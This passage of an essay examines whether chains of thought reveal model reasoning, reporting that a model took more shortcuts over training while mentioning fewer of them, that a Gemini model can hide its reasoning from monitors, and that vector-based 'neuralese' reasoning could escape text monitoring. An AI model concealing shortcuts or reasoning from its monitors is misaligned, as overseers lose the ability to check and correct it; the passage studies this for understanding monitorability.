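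If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Evidently, the model didn't need to write about many of these shortcuts in order to take them. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't take one, especially if training has penalised such mentions.

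A model still needs the text for some tasks. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model can often hide its reasoning from the systems that monitor it, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. One would expect this from Merrill and Sabharwal's results, because a model can choose a shortcut within a single pass, but a long calculation has to go through the text or something else that returns results to the bottom layer.

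### Reasoning in vectors

An ordinary reasoning model reduces its final vector to one token before the next pass, but a model could also feed the vector itself into that pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits. A connectionist would expect a model to reason at least as well without converting its vectors to words between passes.

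*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two methods, Coconut and CODI, that do without the words:

next input = g(final vector)

Here g either leaves the vector unchanged or is a learned function. After a set number of these steps, the model begins to write its answer. According to *The Latent Space* (2026), Coconut's vectors can represent several lines of reasoning at once. At a fork in a maze, for example, a vector could mix the patterns for "left" and "right", and the model could follow both before settling on one. A text can also describe both routes, but only one after the other.

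The published results are promising but modest. BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway with only 150 million weights, updates an internal memory instead of writing out its steps. Piacente (2026) reports in *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* that it solved 29.5% of 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, at $0.0007 per puzzle. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* adds that a small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost, and that many other models have done far better. Words may also be of little help with coloured grids, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model could reason in vectors about a legal argument or a proof.

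Larger models may already work partly in this way. Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. If that architecture feeds vectors back, then Astra, a leading model, does some of its serial reasoning without words.

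Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls such a vector the AI's "language of thought". In Fodor's sense, it would be one only if it had parts and a grammar. Smolensky's tensor products show that a vector can have both. So when a model succeeds without words, that is evidence that its reasoning doesn't require English, but it could still require structured symbols. Coconut and CODI also start from written reasoning, which training replaces with vectors or compresses into them. The vectors may have inherited their structure from sentences, so neither method shows that a model could learn to reason in vectors without written steps to learn from.
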